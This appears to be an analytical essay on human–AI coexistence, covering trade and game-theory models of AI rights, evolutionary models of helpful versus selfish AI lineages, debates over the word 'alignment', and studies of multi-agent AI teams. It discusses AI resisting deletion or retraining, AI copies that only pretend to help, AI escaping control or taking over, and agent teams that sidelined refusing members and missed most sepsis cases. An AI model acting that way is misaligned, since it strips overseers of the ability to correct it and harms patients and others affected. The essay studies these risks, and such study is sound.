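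Optimists often reply with comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in billable work. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour but charges only $300, so Alice hires her. A superintelligent AI might similarly hire people for work it could do faster itself, because it had better uses for its own time or computing power.

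Yudkowsky answers that comparative advantage, also known as Ricardo's law, does not guarantee that "Horses won't get sent to glue factories after cars roll out." *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes this line and sets out to explain it. Suppose a worker's labour is worth 5 a day to an AI, and solar panels on the land that feeds the worker would be worth 50. The AI gains more by trading with the worker than by leaving the worker alone, but it gains the most by taking the land.

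As *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, the theorem assumes that each party has the option of being left alone. It compares trade only with no trade, so one party could still do better by killing the other and taking their things. Yudkowsky also mentions the Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Writers on the subject dispute how much the two sides traded, but even a great deal of trade would be little reassurance, since the Native Americans lost most of their land anyway.

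Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* adds that comparative advantage shows that two parties gain from trade, but not how they divide the gain. So the principle can explain why there might be something to bargain over, but it can't show that people will get much of it or that the AI will bargain at all.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for people. People often dismiss the idea of trade with a superintelligence by saying that we don't trade with ants, and Grace thinks they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, spot leaks behind walls or carry glue into cracks. A million of them eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35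 an hour. People can't force ants to do this work, because all they can do to ants is kill them.

In Grace's view, people don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them. If someone could tell a colony that it would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so the main obstacle to trade with ants doesn't apply.

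Grace's argument shows that a huge difference in power need not end trade, as long as the weaker party can still do something useful. She concedes that people may not stay useful. Ants can do things that people can't, but AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, and people would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. In the honey example, the ants, as the weaker side, are paid for not being a nuisance, and the payments would stop if poison became cheaper than honey.

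### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, have the most developed plan for using trade to keep the peace between people and AI systems. They divide AI systems into three groups by power: those people can reliably control, those that could reliably overpower humanity, and a wide range in between. Their plan is for the middle group, where an AI might win a conflict with people but would take a real risk by starting one.

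They model the present situation as a game. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first and people's second.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

"Attack" here means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals. Deleting an AI or retraining it to want something else counts as a human attack. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

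Salib and Goldstein blame the law for much of this. An AI is its developer's property, and a company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI has reason to resist, and the police and courts would side with the company. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down.

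A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only with certain payoffs. If people could still make the AI work for them but had to treat it better, they might get 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI would then obey, because fighting would get it only 1,000. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 of that to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. An AI would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, since every improvement leaves people with less.

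Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. They argue only from human safety, whereas Sekatskaya's Synthetic Social Contract would grant similar rights partly out of respect for AI systems as agents. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because an attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small deal, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for some computing power.

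In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 a surprise attack would have brought, so peace is worth more than war to both, even though neither cares about the other.

This leaves out the possibility that the trade will end. Suppose each deal has a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, perhaps because the AI is about to stop needing people. The expected value of all future trade is then

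$$\frac{3}{0.001} = 3{,}000,$$

which is less than 5,000, so attacking pays again. Salib and Goldstein write that counting future gains for less would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But when the chance of an ending is above 0.06 percent per deal, no number of deals is enough. Larger or more valuable trade would help, but the expected gains from it still have to exceed the value of an attack.

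Fear can also spoil the bargain. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even with contracts, because nobody wants to be the only one keeping the peace. If peaceful trade is worth $V$ in total and one side thinks there is a chance $q$ that the other will attack, keeping the peace is better only if

$$(1-q)(V - 5{,}000) > 1{,}000q.$$

When $V$ is 10,000, a side should strike first only if it thinks the other is more than 83 percent likely to attack. When $V$ is 5,100, that threshold falls to just over 9 percent. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would itself signal that people mean to cooperate.

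### How powerful is too powerful?

Salib and Goldstein accept that "at the limit of AI power, no human-AI cooperation is possible." They think the limit is a long way off, for two reasons.

One reason coordination might last is that wars destroy resources. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 percent. If they don't fight, they have the other 20 percent to share. This also works when one side is much stronger. If the AI were 99 percent sure to win, it could expect 79.2 percent from war and people 0.8 percent. If they avoided war and split the saved 20 percent equally, the AI would get about 89 percent and people about 11. So people could keep a meaningful share even with almost no chance of victory, as long as fighting them would still destroy a lot. For this reason Salib and Goldstein want people to invest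 in defence, and they raise the possibility of a system that would destroy resources an AI wanted if it took over.

The other reason is comparative advantage, which can last however large the gap in ability is, as long as the AI is short of something that people don't use. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to look after its servers, since keeping people alive doesn't use up chips. If it is short of energy, it does better to take the power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They expect a powerful AI to run into fewer shortages of things people also need, since it might, for example, build fusion reactors.

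That is possible, but chip factories need energy, land and materials. An AI that was short of chips would have reason to build more factories, and in the long run those could compete with people for these resources. The shortage would then protect people only until the AI had time to build the factories.

The expectation that an AI will eventually be able to take everything could also cause trouble before that happens. A side that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later has a reason to strike while it can. Salib and Goldstein use this point against giving AIs only a right not to be deleted, and argue that trade avoids the problem because it makes both sides better off. Trade does give people more to lose by striking early. But if people expect the gains to end once an AI can take everything, they have less and less future trade to protect as that point approaches, and the reason to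 strike first returns.

The rights might even help an AI reach that point. An AI with property could buy weapons, political influence or the means to make itself smarter. In the worst case, a system that people had some chance of defeating would use years of peaceful trade to become one they couldn't defeat. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Salib and Goldstein would also require the systems to report how they used their computing power, and would punish violations severely. These conditions are sensible, but they work only while people can still enforce them.

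Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, a moderately powerful AI would try to take over almost at once, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. This follows from the payoffs in their first table. They acknowledge that other payoffs could fit the situation, including some under which both sides could keep the peace without contracts. In that case, giving AI systems property would be riskier and less beneficial.

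They also treat all AI systems as one player. If there were many powerful systems with different aims, each might want courts and property rights to protect it from the others, and people might benefit from the same protection. But the systems might also agree to exclude people from it.

### Would helpful AI systems outgrow selfish ones?

Salib and Goldstein assume that AI systems plan ahead. Lo and Zhao, finance researchers at MIT, do not need this assumption in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). In their model, AI systems that behave in ways that help them spread become more common, whether or not any of them wants to spread. Lo and Zhao ask when this process would favour systems that benefit people. They call behaviour that benefits people "alignment", but an AI could behave this way without caring about people.

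The model follows lineages of AI, such as all the copies of one company's models. An AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts from a few months to a year. In each generation, every copy either spends part of its resources on helping people or spends everything on making more copies. In a normal generation, the copies that don't help people multiply faster.

Sometimes, though, a shock hits the whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in the software its copies share or a failure of their power supply. The copies then need repair, which people can provide. If people can tell which copies have been helpful, they will mostly repair those. Helping people therefore works like insurance, because it is a small disadvantage in most generations and a large benefit after a disaster.

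| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $f$ | The share of a lineage's behaviour that helps people |
| $p$ | The chance of a shock in each AI generation |
| $c$ | The fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping |
| $s$ | The accuracy of human targeting: people repair a helpful copy with probability $s$ and a selfish one with probability $1-s$ |
| $r$ | $2s-1$, the difference between those two probabilities |
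| $h_H$ | How many copies each repair by people adds to the next generation |
| $h_A$ | How many copies each existing copy adds after a shock through the lineage's own repairs |
| $m$ | How many copies a selfish copy leaves in a normal generation |

Growth compounds over the generations, so the winning lineage is the one with the highest average *logarithm* of growth. The logarithm counts a near-wipeout very heavily. In the simplest case, people target perfectly and the lineage can't repair itself, so its long-run growth is

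$$p\log(f h_H) + (1-p)\log\big(m(1-cf)\big).$$

A lineage that never helps has $f = 0$, and the first shock wipes it out. One that always helps pays the full cost in every normal generation. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{f} = \frac{(1-p)c}{1-cf}, \quad\text{so}\quad f = \frac{p}{c}.$$

Imperfect targeting and self-repair both make the insurance less valuable. If people give no rewards in normal generations, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

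$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{r} - \frac{(1-p)(h_A/h_H)}{r},$$

or 0 if this comes out negative, and 1 if it comes out above 1. The middle term is there because selfish copies get some repairs by mistake, and the last because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of people. The formula applies when $s$ is above one half. If people repair helpful and selfish copies equally often, selection favours no help at all.

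Suppose shocks come once in 50 generations and helping costs 5 percent of a copy's resources, so $p = 0.02$ and $c = 0.05$.

| Targeting accuracy $s$ | Self-repair compared with human repair, $h_A/h_H$ | Favoured share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | About 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | About 0.03 |
| 0.9 | Above about 0.23 | 0 |
| Below about 0.78 | Any | 0 |

Helping people can therefore stop being in an AI's interest before the AI becomes independent of them. In this case, that happens when the AI's own repairs are still less than a quarter as effective as human ones.

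Lo and Zhao describe two ways for AI to reach that point. First, a lineage might build its own repair systems. With $s = 0.9$, a copy that uses 5 percent of its resources to help people gains an extra $0.8h_H$ after a shock, or $16h_H$ per unit of resources used. If a lineage gains more than that by using the same resources for self-repair, selection eliminates helping altogether instead of reducing it gradually. Second, the lineage might grow. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of repair, each copy in a larger AI population gets less, and even modest self-repair becomes relatively more important.

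### When people stop checking

Coordination also depends on people finding out which AI systems are helpful. This takes effort, but the benefits may reach everyone. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check and those who don't, and assume that each group passes on its habits. If both groups benefit equally, the checkers' share of the population falls to zero because only they make the effort, and AI systems then have no reason to be helpful.

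If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only if enough people do it to begin with. When too few do, their checking doesn't change how AI systems behave, so they gain nothing from it. Once the number of checkers passes a critical point, more checking leads to more helpful AI, which makes checking more worthwhile.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that people inherit their habits. A human generation lasts perhaps 25 to 120 AI generations, and people don't usually wait for free-riders to die out. They pay food inspectors out of taxes, so that nobody has to test their own milk. Publicly funded inspectors could work for AI too, as long as they were competent and nobody bought them off. The model is still a fair warning against leaving inspection to volunteers.

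### Some help may not be enough

Even if selection favours some helpful behaviour, people may not survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster and selfish activity makes it grow more slowly, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common. Let $\beta_+$ be the benefit from a unit of helpful activity and $\beta_-$ the harm from a unit of selfish activity. If there is no upper limit to AI's influence, people need the helpful share to be above

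$$\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}.$$

If helpful activity does twice as much good as selfish activity does harm, the required share of helpful activity is one third. The lineage in the third row of the table has a share of only 0.03. If it could also outgrow people without their help, the human population would eventually decline to nothing, even though selection would still favour a small amount of helpful activity.

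An AI population that can't repair itself is less dangerous. As people decline, they become less able to repair AI, and each shock shrinks the AI population further until people can recover. In this case the model does support the old hope that machines that depend on people will spare them, though people might still go through terrible declines before recovering.

In between, the outcome can depend on luck. When human repair capacity grows with the human population, a larger population makes helping more worthwhile for AI, and more help makes the population grow. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with only the timing of the shocks changed. Within ten human generations, helpful behaviour passed the level people needed in 52 percent of the simulations. In one of these, five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI's growth and gave people time to catch up.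 The human population collapsed in another simulation, which had only one early shock and where helpful behaviour didn't pass that level.

### After people lose control

For now, people decide which AI systems to deploy, so they can hold back the selfish ones directly. Lo and Zhao find that this works only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong. In their example, helping slows a copy's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help by 15 percent and escaping human control by 20 percent, while people misjudge one copy in ten. A penalty of between about 12 and 56 percent of growth favours copies that really help. Selfish copies still grow faster than helpful ones if the penalty is weaker than that. Under a stronger penalty, honest copies lose so much when people misjudge them that copies that pretend grow faster.

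Once people can no longer decide which systems spread, the favoured share depends only on what people still do to reward or repair them. Suppose people then treat all AI systems alike. A lineage that always helps loses 5 percent to a selfish rival in each normal generation, so after 50 generations its size relative to the rival falls to about

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077,$$

or a thirteenth of what it was. That could take less than one human lifetime.

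If people keep favouring helpful copies to some degree, the decline can be much slower. In three such simulations, the average share of helpful behaviour was still at least 0.87 during the first human generation (50 AI generations) after control ended, but it was falling towards 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. Good behaviour in the first few decades would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

### How far to trust the model

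Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, and selection favoured enough helpful behaviour for people in only 2.4 percent of them. When they made four of the assumptions more favourable at once, the figure rose to 99.7 percent. Nobody knows which values are realistic, partly because researchers have no record of such shocks to show how often they occur.

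Much also depends on whether copies of the same AI act independently. The insurance works best when a lineage can have some copies helping and others not. But copies of one model may well all make the same choice, and then the lineage has to be entirely helpful or entirely selfish in each generation. With 90 percent targeting accuracy and no self-repair, the balance is

$$0.02 \ln\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right) + 0.98 \ln(0.95) \approx -0.006.$$

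Since this is below zero, selection favours complete selfishness, where independent copies would have had a helpful share of 0.28.

The bleakest results also assume that people give AI nothing in normal times. With 90 percent accuracy, a reward worth 6.25 percent of a selfish copy's normal growth makes up for everything a copy loses by helping, and selection then favours helping all the time, even in an AI that can repair itself. Present AI systems are closer to the case with rewards, because developers build more of what customers pay for (though customers may pay for flattery as well as for real help). This supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on everyday trade over rescue in emergencies. But the reward has to keep pace with AI's growth, so if AI systems come to produce a thousand times as much, people will need a thousand times as much to offer them.

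*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, April 2026) offers a more hopeful model. It borrows the idea of mutualism from ecology, where two species benefit each other, as bees and flowers do. The model covers physical, psychological and social relations between people and AI, and includes conflict as well as mutual benefit. Chakraborty proves that under certain conditions there is exactly one stable balance, which the two populations approach from any starting point. In simulations, well-governed mutualism led to successful coexistence with almost no domination by either side. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, to arrangements that were hard to leave and brought little benefit, or to AI with no room to develop.

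The two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Chakraborty's model, governance helps keep the system stable. Lo and Zhao ask whether the behaviour behind such stability, including people's willingness to govern, would survive competition. Chakraborty's result is therefore useful for describing what good institutions might achieve, but it gives little reassurance if AI systems become strong enough to ignore them.

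### Does matching do any better?

Defenders of matching argue that an AI that values people's welfare for its own sake will protect them even when nobody can make it do so. A parent doesn't need a contract to feed a baby, even though the baby has nothing to offer in return and can't go elsewhere.

A change to the bargaining example shows how much such care could achieve. Suppose the AI can take all 10 units but cares a little about people, and chooses its own share $x$ to maximise

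$$\ln(x) + 0.1\ln(10-x).$$

This AI keeps about 9.1 and leaves people 0.9, which is more than the 0.5 they got by bargaining with an AI whose outside option was 9. People don't have to threaten or offer anything to get this share.

This result depends partly on the logarithms, though, which make each extra unit matter less to the AI than the one before. If every unit mattered equally, an AI that cared a tenth as much about people as about its own projects would take all 10. The AI that collects prime numbers could always use more computing power, so a little kindness might not restrain it. Yudkowsky makes a related point about the Sun. Earth gets less than a billionth of its light, so a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by leaving people their share, but it would still need some reason to do so. Similarly, most very rich people don't give a stranger a billionth of their wealth,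 even though they wouldn't notice the loss.

It also matters whom the AI cares about. A very powerful AI with intent alignment would do what its operator wanted, which would protect everyone else only if the operator cared about them.

The values also have to be in place before the AI becomes too strong to correct. In Salib and Goldstein's game, retraining counts as an attack, and a sufficiently powerful AI could prevent it. But while an AI still depends on people, they will struggle to tell whether it has these values, because an AI that cares about people and one that merely needs them both have reason to behave well. A long record of kept agreements would be good evidence that the incentives worked, but not that the AI would keep its word without them.

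Then the values have to last. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection acts on what AI systems do and not on why, so real kindness that uses up resources becomes less common, just as calculated helpfulness does. Sekatskaya argued that an AI that identified with its values would refuse to delete them. That may be true, but a less caring rival could still outgrow it. Softmax's organic alignment has the same weakness if one group of AI systems stays outside the organism.

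A caring AI could have options that the model leaves out. It might see the danger and put growth first for a while so that it could protect people later. Or it might join with other caring systems to hold back those that didn't care. They would then need to watch each other, share the burden and punish any that cheated, so matching would still depend on coordination, though mostly between AI systems. A caring AI with no serious rivals would avoid the problem, but the outcome would then depend on that AI having the right values.

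Matching therefore addresses the case where an AI can take everything, which agreed terms don't. But nobody has shown how to give a very powerful AI such values reliably, whereas people already know how to write contracts. The obvious compromise is to use agreements while AI systems still need people, and meanwhile learn how to make them care about people. This works only if the agreements don't shorten the time available for that research. If AI systems with property and contracts grow powerful faster than researchers learn to shape their values, people might be safer keeping such systems weak, or not building them yet.

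## Does the word change what researchers work on?

Researchers may have limited time to learn how to shape the values of AI systems, and some critics think the word "alignment" leads them to use that time badly. In the critics' view, the word makes several problems look like one and draws researchers towards whichever problem is easiest to measure.

### One name for six problems

In *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, Grietzer (2024) makes this complaint on behalf of the AI Objectives Institute, which studies AI together with the markets, governments and other institutions around it. Grietzer lists six problems, each of which someone in the field calls "the alignment problem".

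| Problem | How it might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Preventing a takeover by AI agents that develop aims of their own | An AI that runs a company's computers copies itself elsewhere so that nobody can switch it off |
| Making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people | A bank can't find out why its AI refused a loan |
| Getting AI to do a task as specified | An AI translates a contract and leaves out a clause |
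| Making sure AI strengthens people's ability to act for themselves | A student who always asks an AI what to write about can no longer think of a topic |
| Teaching advanced AI agents what people value | A household robot throws away a box of old love letters |
| Getting good results for society in the long run | Every job applicant sends a perfect AI-written letter, and employers can't tell them apart |

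Progress on one of these problems may not help with another. Many machine-learning researchers count work on the third problem, reliability, as alignment work. People who worry mainly about takeover often dismiss it as product improvement under a safer-sounding name. The underlying disagreement is about whether more reliable AI makes a takeover less likely, and Grietzer thinks the two groups would argue about that more openly if they didn't both use the word "alignment".

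Grietzer mainly argues against a view that reduces all six problems to the fifth, and calls it the Berkeley Model after the university where Russell's research group developed the underlying ideas. On this view, advanced AI agents either have human values or are motivated to take over, so teaching them human values both prevents a takeover and secures a good future. Grietzer criticises three assumptions behind it.

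Grietzer disputes the idea that engineers can work out how to give an AI values without caring which values they are, because some values may suit one training method and some another. For instance, a computer can check whether an answer reveals a patient's name, but it takes judgment to tell whether the answer is tactful. A developer who relies on automatic checks will therefore get more privacy than tact, even without deciding that privacy matters more.

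The model also assumes that the main difficulty is teaching an AI what people value. But people treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends care about, and a con artist may know exactly what a victim cares about and still cheat them. A chatbot's behavior also depends on its interface, its instructions and its users' habits, not just on the underlying language model.

The last assumption is that researchers can leave aside the economic and social setting. Peter Eckersley, the institute's late founder, feared that markets would favour powerful AI systems that pursue profit at the public's expense. A company might solve the technical problem completely and then give its AI the wrong goal.

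These are good criticisms of the model, but they are weak objections to the word. Grietzer acknowledges that the model's assumptions no longer dominate technical research as they once did. Researchers moved away from those assumptions and kept the name, so the name can't have limited their work very much.

### Aiming a system and choosing the aim

*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* makes the simpler complaint that one word covers two tasks, which it calls "aimability" and "goalcraft". Aimability means getting an AI to do what its makers or users intend, whether or not that is good. A guided missile is highly aimable, whatever its target. Goalcraft means working out which goals would be best. In Twitter polls run by the essay's author, people divided fairly evenly over which of the two "alignment" means.

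The essay also claims that because goalcraft has no accepted name, people drift towards aimability, where they can quickly improve a score and publish a paper. But quick results would be just as attractive whatever the work was called. The essay's own history also counts against the claim. Yudkowsky's circle had separate terms for the two jobs in the early days and still stopped discussing goals later. The essay attributes this to his decision that people would waste too much time arguing about politics, which has nothing to do with vocabulary.

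*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) takes its title from a term in political theory for words that unite people because nobody has settled what they mean. Hardly anyone objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", but problems arise when a developer writing instructions for the people who rate a model's answers must decide what the raters should look for and who defines it.

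| | Developer defines the terms in detail | Raters use their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| General quality | "Which summary is better?", with pages of guidance on good summaries | "Which answer do you prefer?" |
| A named trait | "Which answer is safer?", by the company's written definition | "Which answer is more harmful?", in whatever sense the rater understands it |

This choice affects what counts as an error. If the developer has defined the terms, raters who disagree have probably misread the guidance, and the developer tries to reduce the disagreement. If raters use their own judgment, their disagreement shows how people differ. When most raters prefer blunt answers and some prefer gentle ones, the first approach treats the minority preference as noise, while the second records it. Kirk and colleagues want developers to state which approach they took and why, but they don't ask for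 a new word.

Developers and researchers often don't say what they mean by "values" or whose values they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment published from 2016 to 2024. It found that 79 percent neither defined nor described "values", 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 percent did not identify whose values they meant.

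Smart and colleagues' sample exaggerates how much the field relies on preferences. They collected papers that cite four well-known works, mostly on training AI with human feedback, and such training nearly always uses preferences. They also report that 53 percent of the papers treated values as static, but pairs of readers agreed on this question only 51 percent of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that the field assumes a constant target.

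A vague word can help companies sell AI systems. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method makes them value-aligned, though nobody had independently evaluated the claim. They also quote a critic who thinks the profit motive often turns alignment work into "product development in disguise". A new word wouldn't prevent this, since a company can be just as vague about a "cooperative" system. Buyers would do better to ask what the system is aligned with and how the company measured that alignment.

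### Ill-defined, unsolvable and insufficient?

Großmann thinks the goal itself is ill-defined, impossible to reach in general, and not enough even if researchers reached it.

Großmann warns against defining alignment by results. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. People at the time would have called it helpful. If transformers later caused a disaster, anyone who judged by results would have to say the AI had been misaligned all along. He would instead judge an AI as negligence law judges people, by what was knowable at the time. This requires a target chosen in advance, and he argues that people disagree about the target, can't state it exactly and keep changing it, partly through performative target shift.

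He is right that calling an AI "aligned" means little until somebody names the target. But that doesn't make every target hopeless, and he accepts that developers can specify narrow ones, such as keeping to a list of approved actions.

His second claim draws on proofs about computation. For ordinary neural networks, checking whether a system meets a requirement on every possible input is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in all cases. For programs in general, no method can always give the right answer. Testing can't guarantee that a system meets the requirement either, because a finite number of tests can't cover an unlimited range of situations.

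As Großmann notes, these are worst-case results, and they don't show that every restricted system is hard to check. No procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop, but it's easy to see that a program that only prints "hello" will. Engineers can also choose to build systems they can check. If a hospital's AI can recommend drugs but has no access to the prescribing system, the hospital doesn't need to analyse the whole network to know that the AI can't prescribe directly. The proofs do rule out a general test that could certify any AI for any situation.

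Großmann's argument from scale has more practical force. If an AI system fails seriously once in a million conversations and has 100 million conversations a day, it will fail seriously about 100 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are bad medical summaries that a doctor will check, but not if they are attacks on power stations.

Whether the problem is solvable also depends on what counts as solving it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts it as solved if people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely use their main beneficial abilities, and have achieved both safety and the benefits. This definition does not require a certificate that covers every possible input. Carlsmith also describes ways to avoid failure without solving the problem, such as getting the benefits without building such agents, or giving up some benefits for safety.

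Großmann's third claim is that aligned systems can still do harm through their effects on society. He cites research on software that sends police to areas with a lot of recorded crime. Officers record more crime wherever they go, so the software sends more officers there, and the cycle can escalate even if every record is accurate. The software may be doing exactly what the police department asked. Similarly, AI can make it so easy to comment on a proposed law that officials can't read all the comments, even though each one is harmless.

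Few people would claim that alignment prevents every such problem. As evidence that some people expect too much of it, Großmann cites a statement from MIRI, which wants AI development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". But MIRI is talking about human extinction, a much narrower worry than social harm in general. Großmann replies that in a complicated society nobody can identify all the routes to catastrophe in advance. He wants governments and companies to watch continually for harmful effects, hold those who deploy AI responsible, and adapt quickly. These measures would be useful even if alignment turned out to be solvable.

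### The defence of a broad name

Some readers of Grietzer's essay defended the word. One compared it with "ethics", which covers rules for allocating donated organs, studies of what different peoples believe is right, and debates about whether moral claims can be true. Someone who says "I study ethics" hasn't told you much, but they've told you more than someone who says "I study philosophy", and you can ask for details.

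Another reader accepted most of the criticisms but saw no better word, and preferred to keep "alignment" as the broad term and add precise terms under it. Researchers already call the second problem on Grietzer's list "interpretability" and the fifth "value alignment". For the first, the reader suggested the deliberately clumsy "AInotkilleveryoneism", but somebody objected that journalists would stop taking the field seriously with that name. The reader knew of no good term for the sixth.

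The comparison with ethics is partly fair, but people don't talk about "the ethics problem" or ask when someone will solve it. The phrase "the alignment problem" probably suggests a single task with an end more than the word "alignment" does. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* suggests asking "how aligned is aligned enough?" instead, because developers know that their methods are unreliable.

No rival name has won general acceptance. Even people who want something very different from Russell's proposal have kept the word, as in "bidirectional alignment", "organic alignment" and "contractual alignment". It hasn't stopped them from proposing coordination, though they have to explain that they mean something unusual by it.

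### Three ways to judge one hospital assistant

What researchers build and measure depends more clearly on their aim than on what they call it. Suppose a hospital gives an AI assistant to a team that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The assistant reads patients' records and warns staff about anyone who may have sepsis.

| Aim | What researchers would build | What they would measure | What would count as failure |
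|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | An assistant that learns which warnings the staff want | How often it does what they say they prefer | It warns them, or stays silent, against their wishes |
| Mutual adjustment | An assistant that adapts to the staff, and training that helps the staff adapt to it | The skill and understanding of both over months | The staff trust it in the wrong cases, or lose skills they still need |
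| Agreed terms | Rules that staff, patients and the assistant can all keep, with a way to contest them | How often anyone breaks a rule, and whether complaints lead to changes | The assistant breaks the rules for one party, or a patient has no way to challenge a decision |

The same data can look good or bad depending on the aim. Imagine these results:

| | First month | Twelfth month |
|---|---|---|
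| Patients on whom staff and assistant agree | 80 percent | 95 percent |
| Sepsis cases they catch together | 90 percent | 92 percent |
| Sepsis cases the staff catch when the assistant is out of action | 80 percent | 65 percent |

A researcher who measures agreement would report a clear success. One who studies mutual adjustment would worry that the staff now follow the assistant without thinking. But the loss of skill has to be weighed against the gain. If the assistant is out of action for a fraction $d$ of the time, the team in the twelfth month catches

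$$0.92(1-d) + 0.65d = 0.92 - 0.27d$$

of all cases. If the staff would have stayed at 80 percent without any assistant, the hospital is better off with one unless it is out of action more than 44 percent of the time. Compared with the first month, though, the team does worse once $d$ passes about 12 percent. Whether the year went well therefore depends on how reliable the hospital's computers are, which the agreement score doesn't measure at all.

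Suppose a manager who is short of beds tells the assistant to warn about fewer patients. If the manager counts as its operator, an assistant that tries to comply is aligned in Christiano's sense. But complying is a failure if staff and patients have agreed that only doctors may change the threshold, and only after a public explanation.

A defender of matching can reply that the hospital chose the wrong target. Doctors want to keep their skills and patients want to live, so a properly matched assistant would take both into account. This is reasonable, but someone has to think of each of these things before anyone measures it. A researcher who starts by studying how skills change over several months will measure the loss of skill as a matter of course. Researchers who study coordination need a target too, because without one they would not notice that a team working smoothly under rules everyone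 accepts was missing half its sepsis cases.

### Well-behaved agents in groups

A hospital may well use several AI agents, and an agent that behaves well alone may behave worse in a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. (This is not the Shen who led the review of 411 papers.) Ten were consulting tasks, such as proposing how to raise a bank's profits. The other two were to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

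Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than a single agent on business goals and worse on ethical ones. When some agents in the consulting teams refused to take part, the rest stopped emailing them and carried on. Single agents refused whole tasks more often, but these refusals explained less than a quarter of the difference in ethics scores on the consulting tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

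The gap depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but did not shrink on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with the two OpenAI models they tried. So developers can't rely on better training of individual agents to carry over to a team, though it sometimes does.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause, using five Claude models. In their version of the sepsis task, treating a patient cost \$4,000, discharging one cost \$500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to write a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than \$1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of at least

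$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445 \text{ dollars.}$$

The two goals were therefore incompatible. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

Some teams, each with one manager and eight programmers, favoured the budget much more than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. On a news task, the same model had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a developer who tested it only on news would not have been warned of the larger gap.

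The main cause on the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix problems they noticed outside their own part. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

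Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the whole system's safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

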